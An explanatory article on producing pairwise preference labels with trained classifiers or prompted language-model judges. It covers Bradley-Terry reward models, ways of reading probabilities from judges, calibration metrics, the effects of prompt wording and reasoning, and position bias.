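# Labelling pairwise preferences with a language-model judge instead of a trained classifier

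## What preference labels are and two ways to produce them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models need many of these labels to train models towards responses people like and to find out which of two models people would rather use. The older way to get them is to pay people to compare responses, then train a classifier on their comparisons to label new pairs. The newer way is to show each pair to a general instruction-following language model and ask which response is better. A model used this way is called a judge, or a prompted judge if it has had no training for the task.

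*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of responses to a prompt asking for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Someone who reads the prompt strictly will pick A, because B names three animals, but someone who likes a full sentence and a little more information may pick B. Mahan and colleagues tried two judges on the pair. The one trained on preference data chose A because it gives exactly two species, while the same model without that training commented that B's longer list could be more helpful.

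A developer may want any of three things from such a pair. The first is the winner, and a label that names it is a hard label. The second is the probability that people would prefer A, and a label that records it (say, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B) is a soft label. The third is a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one system's responses win against another's over many prompts. Labels that name the right winner for every pair can still give the wrong win rate. Suppose that on every prompt 55% of people prefer the first system's response. The true win rate is 55%, and taking one random person's vote per prompt would give about 55% over many prompts. A labeller that always names the majority's choice would give 100%.

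### The target

A comparison x consists of a prompt and two responses, A and B. The probability that a random member of a stated population prefers B is p*(x), and the probability that they prefer A is 1 − p*(x), ignoring ties. A preference probability from a classifier or a judge estimates p*(x).

People do not always agree on which answer is better, so p*(x) can fall between 0 and 1, and the label is not simply a fact about the pair. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compare six chat models' answers to 80 two-turn questions. On first-turn answers, two labellers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when ties were counted as verdicts.

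Very different distributions of p*(x) can produce an agreement rate of about 81%. If every pair splits people nine to one, two independent voters agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If people are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, voters agree 81% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires several votes on the same pair. The difference matters because a perfect predictor of the majority would match a random voter 90% of the time in the first case and 81% in the second.

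Labellers sometimes disagree because they are careless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however clear the difference. Labellers also differ in taste, knowledge and values, so a developer has to decide what to estimate before fitting a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the options: an average over everyone, the preference of a subgroup, each person's own preference, or some robust aggregate. Its running example is PRISM, a dataset of feedback on 21 language models from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The dataset includes information about the participants so that researchers can study how their preferences vary.

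The labels also depend on the instruction people receive. In earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers were asked only to choose the more harmless response, and evasive refusals did well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, told workers to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that engages with the request and explains itself. The measured harmlessness gap between two kinds of model was much smaller than before, which they attribute to the new instruction. A value of p*(x) is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states both the population and the instruction.

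### Training a classifier

A preference classifier is a model that someone has trained on labelled pairs to output a preference probability. The usual kind is the scalar reward model. Its builder takes a pretrained language model, removes the final output layer, and adds a small layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The model reads the prompt with response A and gives r(A), then reads the prompt with response B and gives r(B). It never sees the two responses together. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

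P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the model to lower the average, over all labelled pairs, of

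loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

If A scores 1 higher than B and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31. If 73 people in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1, which corresponds to a 0.73 probability that A is chosen. This is how a classifier can learn probabilities from hard labels alone. When each pair has only one vote, as is common, the classifier has to pool similar pairs, so the accuracy of its probabilities depends on how well it pools them. The same loss can handle soft labels if the loss for "A won" is weighted by A's share and the loss for "B won" by B's. Christiano and colleagues did this for ties, which they recorded as 50/50.

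The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 on one prompt does not imply a better response than a score of 2 on another. The probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred approaches 1 as the difference grows, which is wrong if people sometimes make mistakes. The 10% assumption corrects this by replacing the sigmoid with 0.9 × sigmoid + 0.05, which never rises above 0.95.

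A deeper restriction is that a scalar reward model scores all responses to a prompt on a single scale. If three equal groups of people rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so the model cannot represent a population with these preferences, however common or rare such populations are.

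A joint pairwise classifier reads both responses at once and outputs a result for the pair. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built an early one, which they call PairRanker and Mahan and colleagues call PairRM. A transformer encoder reads the prompt and the two responses as one sequence, separated by markers, so it can relate words in one response directly to words in the other. Each response gets a score that holds only for this pair, and the difference between the two scores is the model's confidence that one beats the other. The argument for the design is that good models produce responses that differ only slightly, and that even people find it hard to grade a response without seeing the alternative.

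Swapping the two responses can change the result of a pairwise comparison, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training. Comparing every pair also takes more computation. A scalar reward model needs 11 passes to score 11 responses, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 110. A faster procedure compares each response with the best one so far and picks a winner after 10 comparisons, though the full set of comparisons gave better results.

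This model's original confidence values do not estimate p*(x), because its makers trained it on automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, with no human votes. The same architecture can also be trained on preference labels. Mahan and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier from the same 8-billion-parameter model on 61,000 pairs with AI-generated labels, and both reached 73 to 74% accuracy on held-out pairs. This is some evidence against using joint reading by default, but joint reading may still help on the near-ties that motivated it, since an average over all pairs would hide that improvement.

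### Prompting a judge

The prompted route needs no labelled pairs to start. Someone writes an instruction that describes what makes a response better, adds the prompt and the two responses, and asks the model to choose. The model outputs a verdict token such as "A" or "B", sometimes after a passage of reasoning, and its probabilities for the possible verdict tokens can serve as a soft label. The developer can change the criterion by editing the instruction, whereas a classifier usually needs new labels. Liu and colleagues describe this method in statistical terms as replacing the human comparison probability with an AI proxy. That description does not settle how well the proxy matches human judgments or how its biases affect later stages.

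A language-model judge can replace the human labels, the trained classifier, or both, and papers on "AI feedback" are easy to misread on this point. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge replaced the human labels for harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues still trained a classifier on the judge's labels and used its scores as the reward. A developer can instead drop the classifier and keep the human labels, either as a gold set (a sample of pairs with trusted labels, for testing the judge) or as data for training the judge further. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that replaces both, in which a general model grades each response from 1 to 10 during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the trained classifiers "discriminative" reward models and the judges "generative" ones, and both terms are common.

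### Uses and history

Labels from either method have the same uses. A developer can train a scalar reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning, in which the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses and receives the reward model's scores as reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. It replaces r(A) with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between A's probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference model. When answering a prompt, a system can also sample several responses and return the one with the highest score, which requires only a ranking of responses to that prompt. Labels can also be used to compare two models by win rate. A small bias in the same direction on every pair distorts the win rate more than large random errors, which average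 out.

This line of work began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots and fitted a reward model to their choices. For most tasks, between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Researchers later applied the same method to language models, typically with tens of thousands of human labels or more.

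In 2022, Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, drew one at random for each comparison, and had the model choose the better response according to it. This produced 182,831 labels, which they mixed with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train a single classifier.

Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in 2023, for use in evaluation. They described judges that compare two answers, grade a single answer, or also see a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with their labellers on 85% of first-turn comparisons without ties, while the labellers agreed with each other on 81%. The higher figure does not mean that GPT-4 judged better than people. In the nine-to-one case above, a judge that always picks the majority's choice matches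 a random voter 90% of the time, while two random voters match each other 82% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then used a general model to produce all the labels for three tasks and compared the resulting policies with ones trained on human labels. They estimated that the machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. Since then, researchers have treated the two methods as competing ways to do the same job. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models on one benchmark, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes judging by language model as a practical paradigm for both evaluation and preference-based training.

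### Measuring an estimate

Comparisons of judges and classifiers often use three measures. One is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the predicted winner is the response that people chose. For a judge, this is usually called agreement. Computing it requires converting soft predictions to hard ones, so predicted probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

The Brier score uses the predicted probability itself, not just which response it favours. It is the average, over all pairs, of the squared difference between the predicted probability that B wins and the outcome, which is 1 if B won and 0 if A won. Lower scores are better.

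Expected calibration error measures only calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, we take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of pairs that B won. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

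To see how they can differ, suppose people split 80 to 20 on every pair, with most preferring A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, and each pair gets one vote.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gives the favourite 0.99 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| Gives the favourite 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the last two predictors, and calibration error does not distinguish the first from the third, although the first is useless for choosing a winner. The Brier score ranks all three correctly. The lowest achievable Brier score here is 0.16 rather than 0, because no predictor can foresee which voter will answer, so a score means little without some idea of how much people disagree on the pairs. On a small gold set, calibration error tends to make a well-calibrated judge look worse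 than it is, because chance alone creates a difference between predicted probability and observed frequency when each bin has only a few pairs.

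## Prompting a judge and reading off a probability

The same model can give different preference probabilities for the same pair, depending on how a developer prompts it and obtains the probability. The developer can ask for a verdict or for a score for each response, and can read the probabilities of the verdict tokens or count votes over repeated runs. These choices affect how often the judge picks the response that people preferred and whether its probability is useful as a soft label.

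### The parts of a judging prompt

Lee and colleagues published their templates, which show the usual layout. A preamble states the task and the criteria. A few worked examples may follow, each with a pair and the correct label. The prompt and the two responses to compare come next. The template ends with a short string such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the natural next token is "1" or "2".

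The preamble can be a sentence or a page. Lee and colleagues wrote a short one that contains only the question of which of two summaries is better, and a long one that resembles instructions for human labellers. The long one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality before the same question. A preamble can also list things to ignore. Mahan and colleagues told their judge to disregard the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants, but a judge can be biased even with such an instruction.

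The prompt's ending has to suit how the developer will read the answer. When Mahan and colleagues wanted reasoning, they asked for a short explanation and then a letter in double square brackets, which a program can find in the text. When they wanted token probabilities, they dropped the brackets and the explanation, so that the first token of the output was A or B. They also removed the option of a tie from the original prompt by Zheng and colleagues.

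A prompt can easily contradict itself. In Lee and colleagues' template for harmlessness, the judge has to choose the more harmful response, but the template ends with "Preferred Response=". The "preferred" response in its examples is therefore the harmful one, and the developer has to flip every verdict before using it as a label.

Lee and colleagues called the model twice to get both a chain of thought and a probability. The first call ended by asking the model to explain which summary was better. The second call contained the original prompt, the model's explanation and the usual ending, and they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from this call.

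### Ranking the pair or scoring each response

In pairwise ranking, the judge reads both responses and names the better one. In pairwise scoring, it reads both and gives each a score. In pointwise scoring, it scores one response at a time, as a scalar reward model does, and the developer compares the scores.

A practical weakness of pointwise scoring is that it can produce many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to judge 7,000 pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, it gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference scores supplied with the data was 60.5% for separate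 scoring and 80.6% for direct comparison.

The reference preferred one response in most of the tied pairs, and direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many responses to which it had given equal scores. The loss came from its coarse scoring, because it used only about 20 different values in Landesberg's main experiment. However, comparing every pair did worse than scoring in a smaller test of picking the best of four responses, with tokens strictly accounted for.

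The right format also depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, GPT-4o did best with pairwise ranking, at 90.5% against 88.0% for pointwise scoring. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did better with pointwise scoring, at 79.3% against 74.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly strong to benefit from seeing both responses.

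They also varied how many verdicts the judge could choose from in pairwise ranking. With two options, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench. Adding a tie lowered this to 73.2%, and a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse" lowered it to 70.0%.

### Four ways to get a probability

**Softmax over the verdict tokens.** Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. Many interfaces report these as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. Suppose a judge has read the pair about ocean animals, and the log-probability is −0.22 for "A" and −1.61 for "B". The softmax turns each back into a probability and divides by their sum:

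P(A) = e^(−0.22) / (e^(−0.22) + e^(−1.61)) = 0.803 / (0.803 + 0.200) = 0.80

The probability depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, here 1.39, and sigmoid(1.39) is also 0.80. The difference therefore plays the same role as r(A) − r(B) in a scalar reward model.

Dividing by the sum can hide the fact that the judge gave little probability to either verdict. Log-probabilities of −2.30 and −3.69 also give 0.80, but they correspond to probabilities of only 0.10 and 0.025. The remaining 87.5% is on other tokens, perhaps the first word of an explanation or a refusal. A developer who checks the sum before dividing will notice that the prompt is not producing verdicts.

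The prompt can ask the judge to write the probability that A is better than B as a number, such as 0.7. This works with any interface, and the judge can reason before giving the number. The number may be coarse, for the same reason that GPT-5's scores were.

The developer runs the judge many times and uses the share of runs that pick A as the probability. This requires some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Lower temperatures make the likelier verdict even more likely, so a verdict with probability 0.80 at temperature 1 has probability 0.94 at temperature 0.5.

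If the judge answers immediately, voting at temperature 1 is only a slow way to estimate the softmax. It adds something when the judge reasons first, because each run can follow a different rationale r. The probability of an A verdict is then an average over rationales:

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A given r), summed over all rationales r

A softmax after one rationale r gives P(A given r) for that rationale alone, while voting estimates the probability of A averaged over the rationales the judge could write. This estimate is noisy. If the true value is 0.8, the share from 32 votes has a standard error of 0.07.

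**The mean of a score distribution.** A judge that scores responses also assigns a probability to each possible score. Lee and colleagues multiplied each score from 1 to 10 by its probability and summed the products, which gives a mean score such as 7.4 where greedy decoding would give 7. Comparing two mean scores shows which response scored higher, but converting them into a preference probability takes another step.

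Suppose A gets 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, while B gets 6 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.7. The most likely score is 7 for both, so greedy decoding gives a tie, although the means are 7.4 and 6.7. One rule that Wang and colleagues tested compares scores drawn at random from the two distributions. A's score is higher with probability 0.58 and equal with probability 0.42, so splitting the ties evenly gives 0.79 for A. Another of their rules divides the difference between the means by a measure of its spread, and it gives 0.76. The probability therefore depends somewhat on which rule the developer chooses.

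None of these methods measures p*(x) directly. A softmax probability reflects the model's uncertainty about its next token, and a vote share reflects how much its verdict varies between runs. A judge can assign A a probability of 0.99 for a pair that splits people two to one, because the prompt asked which response is better, not how many people would choose it. A prompt that has the judge state a probability can at least ask what share of a named population would choose A.

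### How much the wording matters

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on prompt wording in 2023, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue and giving harmless ones. For each task they took 3,000 to 4,000 pairs with human labels. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two results to reduce position bias. They then measured the judge's agreement with the human choice.

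| Prompt for the largest PaLM 2 model | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short preamble, chain of thought | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Long preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Long preamble, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Long preamble, chain of thought | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

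With this many pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so many of the differences are too small to interpret. Chain of thought improved results with the short prompt by more than a percentage point on every task, but did little for the long prompt. Detailed criteria helped with summaries, the task with the most criteria to explain.

Examples lowered agreement on summaries and helpfulness. With eight examples and the long preamble, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%. To check whether they had picked a bad example, Lee and colleagues tried ten others at random, and the best of these only matched the prompt with no examples. On harmlessness, however, adding two examples to the short prompt raised agreement by 2.7 points. This may be partly because the harmlessness template is oddly worded, and the examples make it clear that "preferred" means more harmful.

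Lee and colleagues considered 78.0% agreement good because an earlier estimate put agreement between human labellers on this summary dataset at 73 to 77%. The comparison probably overstates how well the judge did, because they kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and people would presumably agree with each other more often on those pairs too.

Model size affected agreement much more than prompt wording did. Agreement on summaries was 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for a mid-sized one and 78.0% for the largest. On the same task, the best prompt in the table scored 1.9 points higher than the plainest.

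Newer models appear even less sensitive to wording, at least in overall accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports tests of current judges, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on classifying answers as accurate or not, which is easier than predicting a preference. Accuracy was 96.6% with a basic prompt, 96.8% with short examples and 96.0% with long ones. These overall figures don't show larger changes in the judges' errors. The share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% with the basic prompt to 52% with long examples. Long examples also raised accuracy on ambiguous items from 61.8% to 66.3% but lowered it on nearly unanimous ones from 98.1% to 93.6%.

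### The most likely verdict or the whole distribution

Most users of a judge take the verdict or score it writes and ignore the other probabilities. Under greedy decoding, that output is the mode of the judge's distribution. Wang and colleagues compared using the mode with using the mean. They tested four judges in all three formats, with and without reasoning, on the four parts of RewardBench and on MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 cases.

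In pointwise scoring, ties explain most of the mean score's advantage over the most likely score. On a nine-point scale and without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same most likely score in 35% of RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the right response in 69% of those pairs, whereas a tie earns half a point. This accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o tied less often, on 17% of pairs, and gained less, from 84.0% to 88.0%. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied on 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 20% for GPT-4o.

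In pairwise ranking, the mean is the softmax probability, and it picks the same winner as the mode if the judge sees the pair once. Wang and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders, so the mean and mode can differ. If the two written verdicts conflict, the mode gives a tie, but averaging the probabilities picks the verdict with the higher probability.

The mean was also a better soft label. MT-Bench has several human votes for some pairs, so Wang and colleagues could compare the judge's number with the share of people who preferred each response. For pointwise scoring without reasoning, taking the mean cut the average squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B. There is little reason to discard the extra information when the interface already returns it.

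### Reasoning before the verdict

In Wang and colleagues' RewardBench results, chain of thought had opposite effects in the two main formats. All of these results use the mean. Prometheus-2-7B is an open model trained to evaluate text.

| Judge | Pointwise, with reasoning | Pointwise, without | Ranking, with reasoning | Ranking, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
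| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning made every judge worse at pointwise scoring, slightly for GPT-4o and by 7 to 11 points for the small models. Across both scoring formats and both datasets, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But all three small models needed reasoning for pairwise ranking.

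Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning does harm by narrowing the distribution. Once a judge has written a rationale, the verdict mostly follows from it, and the token probabilities no longer reflect the earlier uncertainty. For GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it, so nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1.

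One of Lee and colleagues' sample rationales begins "Summary 2 is better" and then gives its reasons. A softmax taken at the end of such a text measures how reliably the model repeats a choice it has already written down, and provides little information about how close the choice was.

Small models can still benefit from reasoning, because some of them can barely make the comparison without it. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from an AI model. It agreed with 52.25% of the labels when it answered directly, hardly better than guessing, and with 67.75% when it reasoned first and took a majority of 32 votes. Voting probably contributed only a small part of that increase, judging by its effect on their other models.

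All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Many current models have been trained in long reasoning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that skill carries over to judging. It compared Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench's successor. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, the gains were small and sometimes negative. Reasoning used many more tokens throughout. The larger models gained less from it, since they were already more accurate without it.

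Zhang and colleagues read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and it made the judge's decisions worse when it brought in irrelevant considerations. They propose training a router to decide for each pair whether to turn reasoning on, within a fixed token budget. These results probably apply more to judgments of correctness than to judgments of taste. A judge can find an error in one of two proofs by working through the steps, but no similar procedure settles which of two condolence messages people would rather receive.

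*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to matters of taste by studying pairwise judges for tasks without checkable answers. The judges were built from Qwen3-8B and trained on labels from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges matched the larger model's labels more often than the others did, but they had also gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It also does not show how often the judges would agree with people.

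More reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, accuracy was 96.5% at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort.

### Sampling the judge many times

Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several rationales lowered agreement on summaries, even though it ought to reduce the effect of a misleading rationale. One greedy rationale gave 78.0% agreement. Averaging the probabilities from 16 sampled rationales gave 76.2% at temperature 0.3, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0.

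Mahan and colleagues compared one vote with a majority of 32 for judges they had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, at several stages of training and on several test sets. Majority voting raised accuracy in 35 of the 36 comparisons. For one of their best judges, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.6% on UltraFeedback and from 79.2% to 82.6% on RewardBench.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the baselines differ. Lee and colleagues compared many random rationales with one greedy rationale. Mahan and colleagues compared many random rationales with one random rationale, all at temperature 1. With the same judge, sampling at temperature 1 could easily lower accuracy and voting could then recover part of the loss. Lee and colleagues give no figure for a single sampled rationale, and Mahan and colleagues give none for a greedy one, so their results are not enough to tell whether this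 happened.

Voting can only remove errors that vary from run to run. A majority of 31 votes is right about 87% of the time if each vote is right with probability 0.6, but only about 13% of the time if that probability is 0.4. Lee and colleagues found that 4 samples did about as well as 16, which suggests that their losses came from consistently worse rationales rather than a few unlucky ones. In one of their examples, the rationale at temperature 1 credits a summary with a detail that appears only in the other one.

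Training may also be part of the explanation. Mahan and colleagues' judges were trained on rationales sampled at temperature 1, so they had learned to produce good ones at that temperature, whereas PaLM 2 had no training as a judge. The labels also differ, since Lee and colleagues measured agreement with human labels and UltraFeedback's labels come from a model.

One greedy run is therefore a sensible default for a hard label from an untrained judge, and a developer can check on a gold set whether voting improves on it. Repeated runs are easier to justify for a soft label from a judge that reasons, because a single run shows so little of the uncertainty.

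### When the interface returns only text

Some interfaces do not return log-probabilities, so the developer cannot compute a softmax over them. The developer can instead ask the judge to state a probability, count votes over repeated judgments, or switch to an open-weight model, which gives access to all the token probabilities.

Asking the judge to state a probability is the cheapest option, and it may work as well as the alternatives. Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token log-probabilities. This result comes from one dataset, and calibration can differ a great deal between judges and tasks.

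Voting takes more compute, since 32 votes in each order of the responses require 64 calls per pair, and the share will still be off by several points. If all 32 votes in one order go to A, the raw share is 1, and training on that label treats a preference for B as impossible. A standard correction adds one imaginary vote for each side, which gives 33/34, or 0.97.

Even a rough vote share can help a developer decide which pairs to send to a more trustworthy labeller. In Landesberg's data, disagreement between repeated runs better predicted where a reference label would improve the choice than the gap between the judge's scores did, although the correlation was only about 0.26.

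## Finding and reducing systematic errors

Some of a judge's mistakes favour the same kind of response every time, such as the longer one or the one shown first. Running the judge again does not reveal them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 16 judges three to five times on the same pairs at temperature 0. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated its verdicts most reliably, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also favoured one position most strongly. To find such an error, a developer has to change a feature that should not matter and check whether the verdict changes.

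### Position bias

The swap test runs the judge twice on each pair of responses, A and B, reversing their order the second time. If the judge picks the first response both times, it has chosen A once and B once. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge's choice between A and B changes when the order is reversed.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested three PaLM 2 models by showing them each pair of summaries twice, with the order swapped. The largest model chose the summary in the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the mid-sized one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those pairs, the largest model chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the mid-sized model chose the second 91% of the time and the smallest did so 99% of the time.

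The flip rate does not show this direction, so some researchers also report the net lean, which is the share of all verdicts that go to the first position, minus 0.5. Without ties, it equals half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position in both orders and the share on which it picks the second position in both orders. For the largest PaLM 2 model these shares are about 17% and 1%, so the lean is 0.08 and 58% of verdicts went to the first position. A judge whose flips divide evenly between the positions has a lean of zero, but a single verdict from it on any flipped pair is still arbitrary.

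Four sources give flip rates for newer judges. Norman and colleagues used models released up to April 2026. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on documents of several thousand words. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers responses that contain advertising, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a swap test on 1,120 pairs of answers.

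| Responses compared | Source | Judge | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | Norman and colleagues | Median of 16 judges | 9% |
| Answers to hard questions (JudgeBench) | Norman and colleagues | Median of 16 judges | 17% |
| General answers | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% |
| General answers | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Llama-3-8B | 76% |
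| Answers with advertising | *LLMAdBench* | Mean of eight judges | 31% |
| Creative writing | Chen and colleagues | Kimi-K2.6 | 11% |
| Creative writing | Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 46% |
| Creative writing | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 79% |
| Medical reviews | Chen and colleagues | Kimi-K2.6 | 23% |
| Medical reviews | Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 56% |

Studies define a flip slightly differently. Chen and colleagues count a pair only if the judge picks the same position in both orders, while *LLMAdBench* also counts a tie that turns into a win. This difference cannot explain most of the spread in flip rates. In Norman and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 13% of the MT-Bench pairs and 79% of the creative-writing pairs. A low flip rate on short chat answers is therefore poor evidence that a judge will be stable on other tasks.

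Newer and larger models are usually steadier, but there are many exceptions. In Norman and colleagues' results on MT-Bench, the lean was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and only 0.013 for GPT-5.4-mini. They had switched off built-in reasoning in models that had it, which may have affected some of these figures. Reasoning does not reliably make a model steadier either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B flipped on 38% of the medical reviews with reasoning on and 21% with it off.

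Judges change their verdict when the order of the two texts is swapped mostly on pairs that are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small and mid-sized judges compared school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking and for 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Across the judges and two sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs predicted the quality of the ranking well. Overall consistency predicted it less well, and with only 12 data points that relationship could have been due to chance.

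Brocai and Becker conclude that developers should not reject a judge for flipping on close pairs. This advice is reasonable for ranking texts or systems that differ a good deal, but less reassuring for preference labelling, where developers often sample both responses from the same policy and many pairs will be close. Judges also flip on pairs that are not close. GPT-5.2 flipped 46% of the time on creative-writing pairs where at least two of three professional evaluators had agreed on the better piece and the scores clearly differed.

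### Averaging the two orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to run the judge with the two responses in both orders and average the probabilities. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second, the average is 0.575, a slight preference for A. A developer who has only the written verdicts gets "A" from one order and "B" from the other, and can only record a tie.

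A simple model shows what averaging achieves. Let d be the judge's preference for A based on the content, and b its lean towards the first position, both measured in log-odds:

P(A, shown first) = sigmoid(d + b)

P(A, shown second) = sigmoid(d − b)

In the example, d is 0.38 and b is 1.00. The lean helps A in one order and B in the other, so it cannot decide the winner when the two probabilities are averaged. The average is above 0.5 exactly when d is above zero. However, it is closer to 0.5 than the probability the judge would have given without the lean, which is sigmoid(0.38), or 0.59. A stronger lean moves the average even closer to 0.5. With the same d and a lean of 5, the two probabilities are 0.995 and 0.010, and their average is 0.503.

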